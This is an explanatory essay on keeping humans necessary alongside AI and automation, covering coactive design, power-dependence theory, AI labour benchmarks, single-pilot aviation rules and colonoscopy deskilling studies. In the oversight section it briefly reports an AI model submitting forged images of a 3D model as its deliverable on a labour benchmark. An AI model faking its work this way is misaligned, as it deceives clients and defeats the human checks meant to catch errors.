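# Designing AI systems to keep needing people: the safety case and its costs

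## What it means to keep people necessary on purpose

Deliberate interdependence means keeping a human contribution necessary to an activity, by design, rule or contract, even though a machine could replace it. Examples include dockworkers' contracts that restrict automation and software that needs a person's approval before it spends money. Aviation rules that require two pilots in an airliner's cockpit are also an example for those who think one pilot and a computer would be enough. The alternative is substitution, in which a machine takes over an entire task from a person.

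Supporters, including AI researchers, regulators and trade unions, argue that requiring human participation preserves people's ability to oversee machines, their understanding of the work and their bargaining power. Critics answer that competition erodes these requirements, that they make results worse, or that they keep people in unnecessary jobs.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction, to pay its suppliers. In one version, the agent prepares each payment and waits for a clerk to press an approval button, but the company can switch that step off in the settings. In the other, the bank releases money only with a cryptographic key, which the clerk holds on her own device and the agent cannot copy. On an ordinary day the two versions look alike, because the agent proposes each payment and the clerk approves it. If the company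 later wants to do without the clerk, it can change a setting in the first version, but in the second it still needs her key.

### Joint activity and coactive design

The idea that people and machines should rely on each other comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended language scholar Herbert Clark's account of conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. They define an activity as joint when the parties intend to work together and what each does depends in some significant way on what the other does. They quote co-author Woods: "It's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all." Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not performing a duet, and two researchers who each write half of a paper and then join the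 halves are working in parallel rather than jointly.

People sometimes act jointly out of necessity, because neither party could manage alone. They also do it even when they could manage alone, for enrichment, efficiency, collegiality or resilience (people with different perspectives catch more errors), or because they are coerced, as when a boss assigns a job to a group. Whatever the reason, the parties must be able to predict each other, share enough knowledge to understand each other's signals, and redirect each other. They also enter what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to keep the coordination going and to give notice before dropping out. In their example, Alice leads Bob home from a party in a two-car convoy. She slows down, avoids shortcuts, and owes him a signal if she means to leave. A company that turned off the approval button without telling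 the clerk would have broken the compact.

The same group of researchers also applied these ideas to machines. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already named two properties that designers should build in from the beginning in *How to make automated systems team players*: users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and be able to redirect it. Klein, Woods and colleagues expanded the list to ten in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*.

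*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for building robots that work with people, gives the fullest definitions of dependence and interdependence. An entity's capacity is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources it needs to perform an activity competently by itself, and it is dependent when it lacks some of that capacity. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties use to manage their dependences in a joint activity. A dependence is hard if the activity cannot go ahead without the other party, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move a heavier load. It is soft if the activity could go ahead anyway but the other party's help would improve it. For example, a robot that usually recognises a coffee mug but sometimes fails is more reliable when a person confirms what it sees. Johnson and colleagues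 observed that handling soft dependences well often separates great teams from good ones.

Managing either kind takes three properties. Observability means letting others see the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the task and its surroundings. Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on one's actions when planning their own. Directability means being able to direct others and take direction from them. With the payment agent, the clerk should see the payee, the amount and the reason, and be able to refuse or amend the payment. She should also be able to count on the agent not to split a large payment into small ones to get under a limit.

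All this was partly a criticism of the usual way of describing automation, a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 in a study of remotely operated underwater robots. It runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, objected that the levels have no true order, that they mix doing the task with coordinating it, and that they give a designer no guidance. The scale also blurs two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, which is the ability to work without help, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A machine in the middle of the scale may be able to do the whole task but not be free to start it. Both versions of the payment agent belong at level 5, where the computer executes if the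 human approves, so the scale doesn't capture the one difference between them that matters here. Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations*, however, went back to a later framework built on the levels because they found that its rivals, including coactive design, offered no clear guidance either.

### When a machine can do the whole job

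The joint-activity researchers wrote when machines clearly needed people. Under their method, a designer looks for a team member who lacks some capacity and another who can supply it. As machines acquire the missing capacities, the hard dependences based on incapacity disappear, and the remaining human contributions are soft. The clerk may still occasionally catch an odd invoice, but the payments would go out without her. More recent researchers in the same tradition still prefer supporting people to replacing them. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) reviews 120 articles and draws from them fourteen rules of thumb that treat technology as a supporting tool. That preference becomes much harder to justify once the person no longer adds anything to the result.

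Coactive design also allows for dependence that doesn't come from a lack of capacity. Johnson and colleagues distinguish such a lack from "regulatory relationships", such as an authority that permits or prohibits an action. Their 2011 diagram of a computer that can do all the task work itself still shows human approval as a hard constraint. They also explain how such dependences arise. A guide dog supplies navigation for a person who lacks the capacity to see, but someone must then control where the dog leads. That need didn't exist before the dog and would vanish with it. Approval of payments is the same type of dependence, because it exists as a result of the company handing its payments to an agent, not because of any weakness in the agent.

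Deliberate interdependence means making a dependence hard where the machine's abilities alone would leave it soft. How hard it is depends on who is dependent. The approval button is a hard dependence for the agent, provided the agent cannot reach the settings, but a soft one for the company, which can turn the button off at any time. The key is a hard dependence for both, at least until the bank agrees to accept a different key.

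None of this would matter much if AI were far from being able to replace human workers. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures substitution directly. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project took them 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work fulfils the brief at least as well as the professional's and would satisfy a reasonable client. In October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%.

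By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the index. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9, and the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at 41.3% at a high effort setting, against 17.9% to 21.3% for the three other models with a score. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the July agents worked with an added critic, a second agent that inspected each deliverable and sent it back for repair, and had different spending limits, $150 a project for the leader and $50 for the rest. A client who wants a finished design has little reason to care whether the improvement came from the model or from the setup around it.

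The index covers self-contained computer work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour and projects that require interaction with other people, and even the best-scoring model failed more than half of the projects they included. In a separate trial, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Still, the best score on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months, so for a large minority of the projects it covers, a buyer can already choose whether to involve a person at all.

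### Oversight, understanding and leverage

People want to stay necessary for different reasons, and an arrangement that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

Oversight is a person's ability to notice, question, stop or correct what a machine does. The button and the key both let the clerk stop a payment, but whether she stops the right ones depends on what she can see. In 2011 Johnson and colleagues wrote that a human approver needs the computer to provide an action to approve, the reasoning behind it and a level of confidence. They also warned that if the computer may choose an action without a human request, the person loses both control over the choice and sight of the options. Even when the work is open to inspection, checking it takes effort. 新智元 recounts a case from the Remote Labor Index in which GPT-5.5 handed in forged images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the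 model and inspected its geometry could have found out. A clerk who approves whatever looks tidy would have let the images through whether she had a button or a key.

Understanding is the knowledge of the work that people keep by doing it. A clerk who matches invoices against deliveries learns which supplier overcharges and which one always bills twice in December, but a clerk who only authorizes payments doesn't. The second clerk is also at risk of deskilling, which means losing an ability after a machine takes over the work that used it. Preserving understanding therefore requires people to keep doing the substantive work, which takes far more of their time than authorizing it.

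Leverage is the power people have because others need their cooperation and would lose by its withdrawal. Coactive design came close to this subject and passed on. Johnson and colleagues quote the social psychologists Thibaut and Kelley, for whom mutual dependence gives each side some power over the other, and then remark that this describes only one type of interdependence. A sociologist had by then built a whole theory on it. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation and never to a person alone, so that "X has power" is an empty statement until one adds over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

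Pab = Dba

B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide or withhold, and less as B finds other ways to get it. Emerson left the exact form of this relationship to empirical research, so we can use the rule to predict whether dependence will rise or fall, but not by how much.

The directions are enough to tell the two payment agents apart. With the button, the company can switch to another way of paying its suppliers by changing one setting, so the clerk has almost no leverage, however many payments she approves in a day. With the key, the company has no other way to pay them, and her refusal would hurt it. A duplicate key in the manager's safe would take most of that leverage from her without changing her daily work.

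Emerson illustrates this with two children who are each other's only playmates and take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child who now has two friends depends less on the old one and slowly comes to dominate their games, although the old friend is as good a playmate as before. A machine that can do a worker's job has the same effect as the new child as soon as the employer could use it, even if nobody has lost a job yet. The same reasoning, applied to a whole economy, underlies the fear that people will lose their influence over institutions that no longer need their labour.

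The rule also runs in the other direction, with Pba = Dab. The clerk depends on the company for her wage. The company needs someone to hold the key, but if it can easily hire another clerk, it can give the key to someone more obliging. Emerson derived four ways in which an unequal relation can move back towards balance. The weaker party can want less or find alternatives of its own. The stronger party can come to value the relation more, for instance because it brings status, or it can lose its alternatives. Emerson placed coalitions in this last category, with the organisation of labour as his historical example. Deliberate interdependence belongs there too, because the company can replace one clerk who refuses to use her key but has to negotiate if every keyholder refuses together.

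### Which reasons outlast better machines

In *The Boundaries of Automation* (July 2026), Fourati, Schütze and colleagues asked whether human participation has any basis that better AI would not remove. They distinguish three grounds for participation.

The technical, or complementarity, reason for keeping people necessary is that they can do some things AI cannot, and that people and AI do some things better together. In food development, for example, an AI system can propose recipes while people taste and smell the results. The joint-activity researchers mostly relied on this reason. Fourati and colleagues expect it to stop holding as AI improves, unless some of AI's limitations or some useful differences between people and AI persist.

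The normative or developmental reason for keeping people necessary applies where taking part is valuable in itself. A physician who is responsible for a treatment has to review and authorise it, and a student works through a proof to learn how to do it. This reason still holds as AI improves, assuming people continue to value participation.

Their main interest is the emergence ground. In some tasks nobody knows in advance what would count as success, and the person finds out by reacting to attempts. Someone asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and realises that what they want is a warm neighbourhood café. Ordinary optimisation holds the initial target fixed and improves the product. Fourati and colleagues instead let the target change, and write

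G(t+1) = Φ(H(t))

where G is the target, H(t) is the whole history of the interaction up to round t, and Φ is the process that updates the target. Since the target does not exist before the interaction, they argue, no increase in the machine's ability can make the interaction superfluous. This is the only one of the three grounds that they expect to survive without conditions.

An obvious objection is that a good enough system could predict which café the person would end up choosing and suggest it immediately. Fourati and colleagues reply that the person might well reject it, because they never made the comparisons that would have made it attractive. If the system adds an explanation that wins the person over, then the explanation has formed the person's target, and the joint process has only shrunk to a single exchange. This reply preserves the principle but weakens it, because the person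 does little more than agree with one persuasive message. They also offer a simple model in which the chance of reconstructing a person's exact path falls exponentially with the number of rounds, but the system doesn't need the exact path if the user would be content with any of several good cafés.

Fourati and colleagues grant that tasks with a settled target, such as converting units or formatting references, can run largely without people. Paying an invoice that matches an order is one such task. The emergence ground is a reason to keep whoever works out what the company should be buying, but not the clerk who pays the invoice. The normative ground might be a reason to keep somebody answerable for the money, but an approval button satisfies it as well as a key does. Leverage fits under none of the three grounds, because its value lies in the ability to refuse, and a person can have a real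 part in shaping a result without having any power over those who own the machine.

### Instability and waste

Where a machine can do the whole job, people stay involved only as long as someone keeps choosing to involve them. This is the objection from instability, and Emerson's theory shows why it is serious. A party that depends on another always has a reason to look for alternatives. The company that cannot pay its suppliers without the clerk will ask the bank for a second key, or look for a bank that requires none. The search becomes urgent if a competitor can pay its suppliers at midnight without a clerk. The more leverage the key gives the clerk, the more the company gains by getting around it, so others have the most reason to undo the arrangements that protect people best.

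The objection from waste is that even if the arrangement holds, a hard dependence created on purpose need not improve the work, whereas a soft dependence, in the sense used in coactive design, is justified by doing so. If the agent pays the right amounts to the right suppliers, the clerk adds a wage and a delay, and on a day when she is ill or wrongly refuses a payment, the result is worse than it would have been without her. She also spends her working life on a step that she knows the machine does not require. Supporters can answer that she is insurance against a rare and expensive error, or against a future in which nobody has to ask for her consent. That answer is reasonable, since insurance looks like waste in any year without a claim, but it needs an estimate of the risk and has to address the possibility that a spending limit or a monthly audit would cover the same risk for less. Those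 estimates depend on how often the machine errs, how much an error costs, and whether a clerk who has approved four hundred good payments in a week would notice the bad one, all of which differ from one trade to another.

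## Two pilots in the airliner cockpit

One pilot can fly a modern airliner alone, and does so briefly whenever the other leaves the cockpit, but regulators require airlines to use at least two. On an ordinary flight, the second pilot is what coactive design calls a soft dependence, and the law makes her a hard one. Pilots, manufacturers and regulators have argued for years about what she adds, so aviation has unusually detailed evidence on whether a second person is worth her wage.

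### What the second pilot does

In Europe, two rules keep a second pilot in the cockpit. The first requires the manufacturer of a large aeroplane to establish the smallest crew that can fly it safely. According to Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (single-pilot operations) (2025), a manufacturer proposing a crew of one would need to show that the pilot can control the flight path, avoid collisions, navigate, communicate, run the engines and other systems, and make command decisions in every phase of flight, with all the necessary controls within reach. The second rule requires airlines to use two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. An airline that bought an airliner certified for one pilot would still have to supply two.

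Some small jets are approved for a single pilot. The HondaJet, for example, can be flown by one pilot if its autopilot works and the pilot has the handbooks of normal and emergency procedures to hand. Rutten and colleagues say airliners are treated more strictly partly because more lives are at stake, since a large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers.

An airline crew divides its work between a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot, and a pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments, usually handles the radio and checks what the other does. If the pilot flying sets the wrong altitude, the pilot monitoring should notice and speak up, and she can also take the controls. She is better placed to catch an error than a clerk who only presses an approval button, because she does part of the work herself and already knows the state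 of the flight when something goes wrong.

A second pilot matters most when the other pilot falls ill. Airlines train pilots to watch each other for incapacitation, which ranges from sudden death to mild confusion. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites a 1971 experiment in which a simulated case of subtle incapacitation went unnoticed for 30 seconds to four minutes, with an average of 90 seconds. American records from 1980 to 1989 contain 32 incapacitations in charter and other on-demand flying, with 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations over the same years, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. Charter and airline flying differ in other ways, so the contrast exaggerates the effect of having a second pilot.

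### The manufacturers' proposals

Long-haul flights carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two fly. Manufacturers proposed to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that on such flights one pilot could be alone at the controls during cruise while the other slept. They call this extended minimum crew operations, or eMCO. AviTrader, a trade publication, named the Airbus A350 as a candidate and Boeing's 787 and 777X as possible ones.

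A solo period would last two to two and a half hours. Before it began, the crew would check that the autopilot was engaged, no relevant system had failed and no bad weather was expected. They would then brief each other on what to do if something went wrong. If it did, the pilot flying would wake the other. The idea extends existing European guidance, which allows one pilot a nap of up to 45 minutes in cruise, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before that pilot may take control.

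The more ambitious proposal is to have a single pilot from take-off to landing. Rutten and colleagues reviewed the versions in the literature. They rejected the simplest, changing the rule but not the aircraft, because regulators accept a lower level of safety in small aircraft than in airliners. In another version, a flight attendant or another employee on board could be trained as a backup, but that person would have to be on every flight and keep in practice. A pilot on the ground could help instead, but the radio link would have to be secure and reliable, and the airline would save nothing if that pilot served only one flight at a time.

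The remaining option is automation. If the only pilot collapses during take-off or landing, the aircraft has to take over almost at once, so it must be able to abort or complete a take-off, choose an airport and land by itself. Rutten and colleagues concluded that a one-pilot airliner must in practice be capable of autonomous flight, and that the pilot would add value by making decisions about unforeseen events. The first pilot would then be a soft dependence as well, so the debate about whether airliners need a second pilot is also an early debate about whether they need the first.

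### The European study

EASA commissioned a study of both proposals with money from the European Union's research programme. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) carried it out with the German Aerospace Centre (DLR), the research firm Deep Blue and other specialists. The final reports came out in June 2025.

The researchers first described how a normal crew handles many situations, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or an unruly passenger, and then worked out what would change if one pilot flew alone while the other slept. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, studied fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the other, which took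 place in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 and tested workload, awareness and decision-making in normal flight and during failures.

Sudden collapse is the rarer form of pilot incapacitation. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) puts medical incapacitation at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours. Pilots in its survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand flight hours, more than four thousand times as often. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. Pilot unions, whose members have a stake in the result, also helped distribute it. Even if the true figure were a hundred times lower, though, subtle cases would far outnumber medical emergencies, and they are the hardest for instruments to detect. A colleague can see sweating, drooping eyelids or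 an illogical input, and can ask a question. Eye trackers and cameras measure only some of this, and pilots would probably refuse to wear anything more intrusive. A system that monitors for odd inputs is of little use in cruise, when pilots may make no inputs for hours. Cabin crew could look in every fifteen minutes, but a serious problem could develop between checks, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

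Being alone also makes incapacitation more likely. In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Pilots also reported boredom, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The resting pilot is a slow backup, since sleep inertia can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking. Many pilots in the A350 experiment found it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period during an emergency, especially if the captain was the one waking up. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to put on an oxygen mask, and the resting pilot would have to wake up first.

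The workload results were more mixed. Pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower during uneventful solo flight. It could become high in a complex failure, although this varied a lot between crews. Pilots who called their colleague back early had an easier time than those who waited. When an engine fire followed an interrupted solo period, crew performance did not drop measurably compared with a normal flight. But in that test the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part.

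The researchers found no substitute for a second pilot's cross-checking. Software could check some predictable actions, but a lone pilot would have to check most of their own decisions, and someone who misjudged a situation once may well misjudge it again. One pilot in the A350 experiment chose an unsuitable diversion airport during a medical emergency, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. This is a single case, but airlines pay a second pilot to catch this kind of error. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them, about as long as the solo period, and the pilot flying may not leave the seat.

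EASA concluded that, for cockpits as they are designed today and as far as the study could establish, the equal safety of solo cruise and two-pilot flight "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Rutten and colleagues did not find that solo cruise would cause a particular number of accidents. They also could not estimate how well the cockpits that manufacturers intend to build would work, because the manufacturers said these would monitor the pilot and help with briefings and failures but gave no details. A system that detected drowsiness as reliably as a colleague does would remove one of the researchers' main objections, but the loss of cross-checking would need a separate solution.

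### The American Citation jets

For decades, pilots in the United States flew some older Cessna Citations alone, although the type certificates for these business jets require two pilots. In 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempted the manufacturer from that requirement, and it later granted exemptions to training schools, which could then authorise individual pilots to fly alone. The FAA ended the practice on 28 September 2026 with its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026).

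One reason was widespread cheating and neglect. After a review that began in 2024, the FAA reported incomplete records, training in devices that the exemptions did not allow, and improper checks of pilots' proficiency, some with falsified records. Of the 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended because they had broken the conditions or had not answered the agency's questions. The arrangement was also hard to supervise, because a school had no further contact with the pilots it had authorised, and a pilot might not know that the school's exemption had lapsed. The exemptions had in effect replaced a second pilot with a set of conditions, and compliance declined without anyone noticing, since a falsified check is harder to spot than an empty seat.

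The FAA's other main reason was the accident record. Over 18 years, the exempted jets flown by one pilot had accidents at about twice the rate of smaller Citation models approved for single-pilot flight. Both groups in the FAA's notice flew with one pilot, so the comparison cannot measure what a second pilot adds, although the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, presented it in October as a comparison with two-pilot operations, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). The figure suggests that flying alone is more dangerous in a jet designed for two pilots than in a jet designed for one, but the age of the aircraft or the poor training might also explain the gap. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft, so the gap per flight hour could be larger or smaller. It would disappear if the exempted jets each flew about twice as many hours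 as the others.

The notice also cites two recent crashes. A crash near San Diego in May 2025 killed six people on board and injured eight on the ground, and the FAA determined that the pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. A crash at Statesville, North Carolina, in December 2025 killed all seven people on board a jet that had no qualified second pilot. Investigators had not determined a probable cause for either crash when the FAA acted.

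Owners and business-aviation groups objected that the decision punished careful pilots along with careless ones and came without direct warning. Ryan's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (2026) reports that the owners' association, Citation Jet Pilots, filed freedom-of-information requests for the FAA's data. Those requests are fair, since flight hours could change the result in either direction. The groups also asked for a 90-day pause and a joint working group, according to Ryan's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* (2026). By late October, Bedford had agreed to keep talking and showed interest in combining extra training with approved aircraft modifications, but the FAA had not changed its policy.

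### Who saves and who pays

Solo cruise is attractive because a long flight could leave with fewer pilots. Going from three to two would cut the pilots needed for that flight by a third, which would also help when pilots are scarce. Rutten and colleagues, however, found almost no savings in the proposal as it stood. They assumed that Europe would not relax its limits on how long pilots may work, and under those limits a flight with solo cruise needs as many pilots as before. The airline would also have to pay for new procedures and training, and for systems to detect incapacitation, keep the aircraft safe and reduce the workload. The business case therefore depends on relaxing a second safety rule, the one on fatigue, and the simulator results make that harder to do.

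The saving would be clearer if one pilot flew the whole flight, because that would halve the usual crew of two. Spending on automation or ground staff would offset some of it. Airlines would also lose the seat where future captains learn beside an experienced pilot, and nobody knows yet what replacing that training would cost.

Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs as well as in safety. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) in North America and the international federation of pilots' associations lead a campaign called Safety Starts with 2. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined it in December 2026, acting on a 2024 resolution by its member unions, which represent nearly 16.5 million workers. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argued that two pilots make flights safer because they check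 each other, share the work in an emergency, and replace each other if one falls ill. The European study supports each of these points for present aircraft. On its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, the ITF also calls reduced crews the leading edge of "automation-driven de-staffing across aviation". This is a concern about employment, which railway unions share when they defend the size of train crews.

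The manufacturers want to sell aircraft that cost less to operate, so both sides have a stake in the outcome. Pilots' leverage doesn't depend much on the second seat, because if the law requires even one pilot, that pilot can ground an aircraft by refusing to fly. The second seat protects the number of jobs and the safety of the flight.

### Keeping the pilots able to fly

Two pilots are a poor safeguard if neither can fly well without the autopilot. Rutten and colleagues list the loss of manual flying skills among the dangers of further automation, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted such losses among the ironies of automation. To counter this, the FAA issued a safety alert in January 2013 encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload is low, as well as in training.

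Hand-flying keeps people necessary in a weaker sense than the crew rule does. The autopilot could fly the approach, but the pilot flies it anyway to keep the skill. This adds no wages, because the pilot is already there, but it adds some workload and some room for error, which the pilot monitoring can help to contain. The alert was only advice, so an airline that prefers the smoothness of the autopilot can discourage hand-flying, and its pilots' skills may fade for years before an emergency exposes the loss.

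Leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise would have little effect on hand-flying practice, since pilots rarely fly by hand at that stage. An airliner with only one pilot aboard would have a much larger effect, because that pilot would mostly supervise an aircraft that could fly itself and would have no colleague to catch mistakes when practising by hand.

### Why the rule has lasted

The company that employed the payment clerk had a reason to get rid of her as soon as a rival could pay its suppliers at midnight. A European airline doesn't face that pressure from other airlines under the same rule, because none of them can undercut it by flying with only one pilot. The pressure falls on the regulator instead, and manufacturers have to make their case in public, where unions can answer it. However, the rule protects airlines only from competitors that are also bound by it. If one large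 country allowed solo cruise with longer duty periods, its airlines would gain an advantage on intercontinental routes, and competitors elsewhere would ask their own regulators to allow the same.

Whoever wants to remove the pilot must also prove that doing so is safe. Ryan's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (2026) quotes Bedford's test for an exemption: "Can we find an alternative that will give us an equivalent level of safety?" EASA applies the same standard to solo cruise. Under this standard, missing evidence favours keeping the second pilot. When the manufacturers withheld the details of their systems, the European researchers could not credit those systems with any effect, and the rule did not change. If the unions had needed to prove that solo cruise was dangerous, the same gaps would have counted against them.

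It is hard for an applicant to show that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two, because two-pilot airlines set a demanding standard and the events that matter are rare. At 0.45 medical incapacitations per million hours, the expected number in a trial of 100,000 solo hours is 0.045. A perfect record in that trial would be almost no evidence of how the system handles a collapsed pilot, so the applicant has to rely on simulators, engineering analysis and the performance of each component.

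A regulator can also shift the burden of proof, as the FAA did with the Citations. In 1984 it told worried commenters that no data specifically showed a loss of safety when one pilot flew instead of two, and it expected to get data for future rules from the exemption. Critics therefore had to show harm, and single-pilot flying continued for some forty years. In 2026 the FAA asked whether the exemptions provided equivalent safety and decided that they didn't, so the owners now need evidence.

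The second pilot remains necessary only until automation passes the test for replacing one. EASA has moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). It wants manufacturers to first prove new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots, including systems that monitor alertness and reduce workload. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expected advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly to remain in research for years as a result. EASA is still working on the rules, and in June 2026 it extended its AI guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Meanwhile, two-pilot crews will fly with the new systems and record how often the systems catch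 what a second pilot would have caught. A manufacturer would need that evidence to remove one of the pilots.

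## Doctors working with AI: lost skill and the price of keeping the doctor in

Pilots who fly by hand to stay in practice guard against a problem that Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation*, mainly for people who run industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. An operator who has only watched the controls for months loses the fine timing that manual control requires, and takes over as a beginner just when something has gone wrong. Watching is also difficult, because even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge called it "an impossible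 task" for the operator to check those decisions. She also reported a worry that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. She suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator.

Medicine is a good place to test these ideas because the relevant events are far more common than, for example, an airline pilot collapsing at the controls. A doctor who examines the bowel finds a suspicious growth in roughly one patient in four, so a study of a few thousand patients can show whether doctors have got worse at finding them.

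### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything in the video that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the bowel wall. The usual measure of an endoscopist's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer cancers later.

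Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their unassisted detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

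The study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because it compares two periods and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani said that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might just have changed their habits. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to distinguish rushed examinations from lost skill. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with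 the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway.

Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of 734 examinations in the same months, compared with 28.4% before they had any software. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more hurried, in which case AI was not the cause. Or perhaps relying on the software made the doctors less attentive whether or not they were using it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards over-reliance, and point out that it would also affect earlier trials of the software. If the doctors in those trials also used AI on other patients, their unassisted results may have been worse than normal, which would make the software look better than it is.

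The study found no fall in advanced adenomas, the growths closest to cancer. The average number found per examination was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, but advanced adenomas are rare enough that a study of this size could easily miss a change.

### Later studies of unassisted detection

Two later studies found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, matching assisted patients with similar unassisted ones. Unassisted detection rates did not fall over the three years, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. As in Poland, the centre carried out examinations with and without the software during the same period. However, doctors also learn from three years of ordinary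 work, which could hide a loss of skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a trial at three Norwegian clinics in which 13 doctors worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a stand-in for the adenoma rate that needs no laboratory test. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the patients, the last figure was no better or worse than the first. The rates for the six experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, differences that chance could explain. Their odds of finding a polyp after the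 software was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A modest loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely for these doctors.

Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the Polish study, think the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unassisted work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline may come from a habit of relying on the software, which fades after doctors stop using it. That would be better than a lasting loss of skill, but it would help little if the software suddenly failed, because the habit would not have had time to fade.

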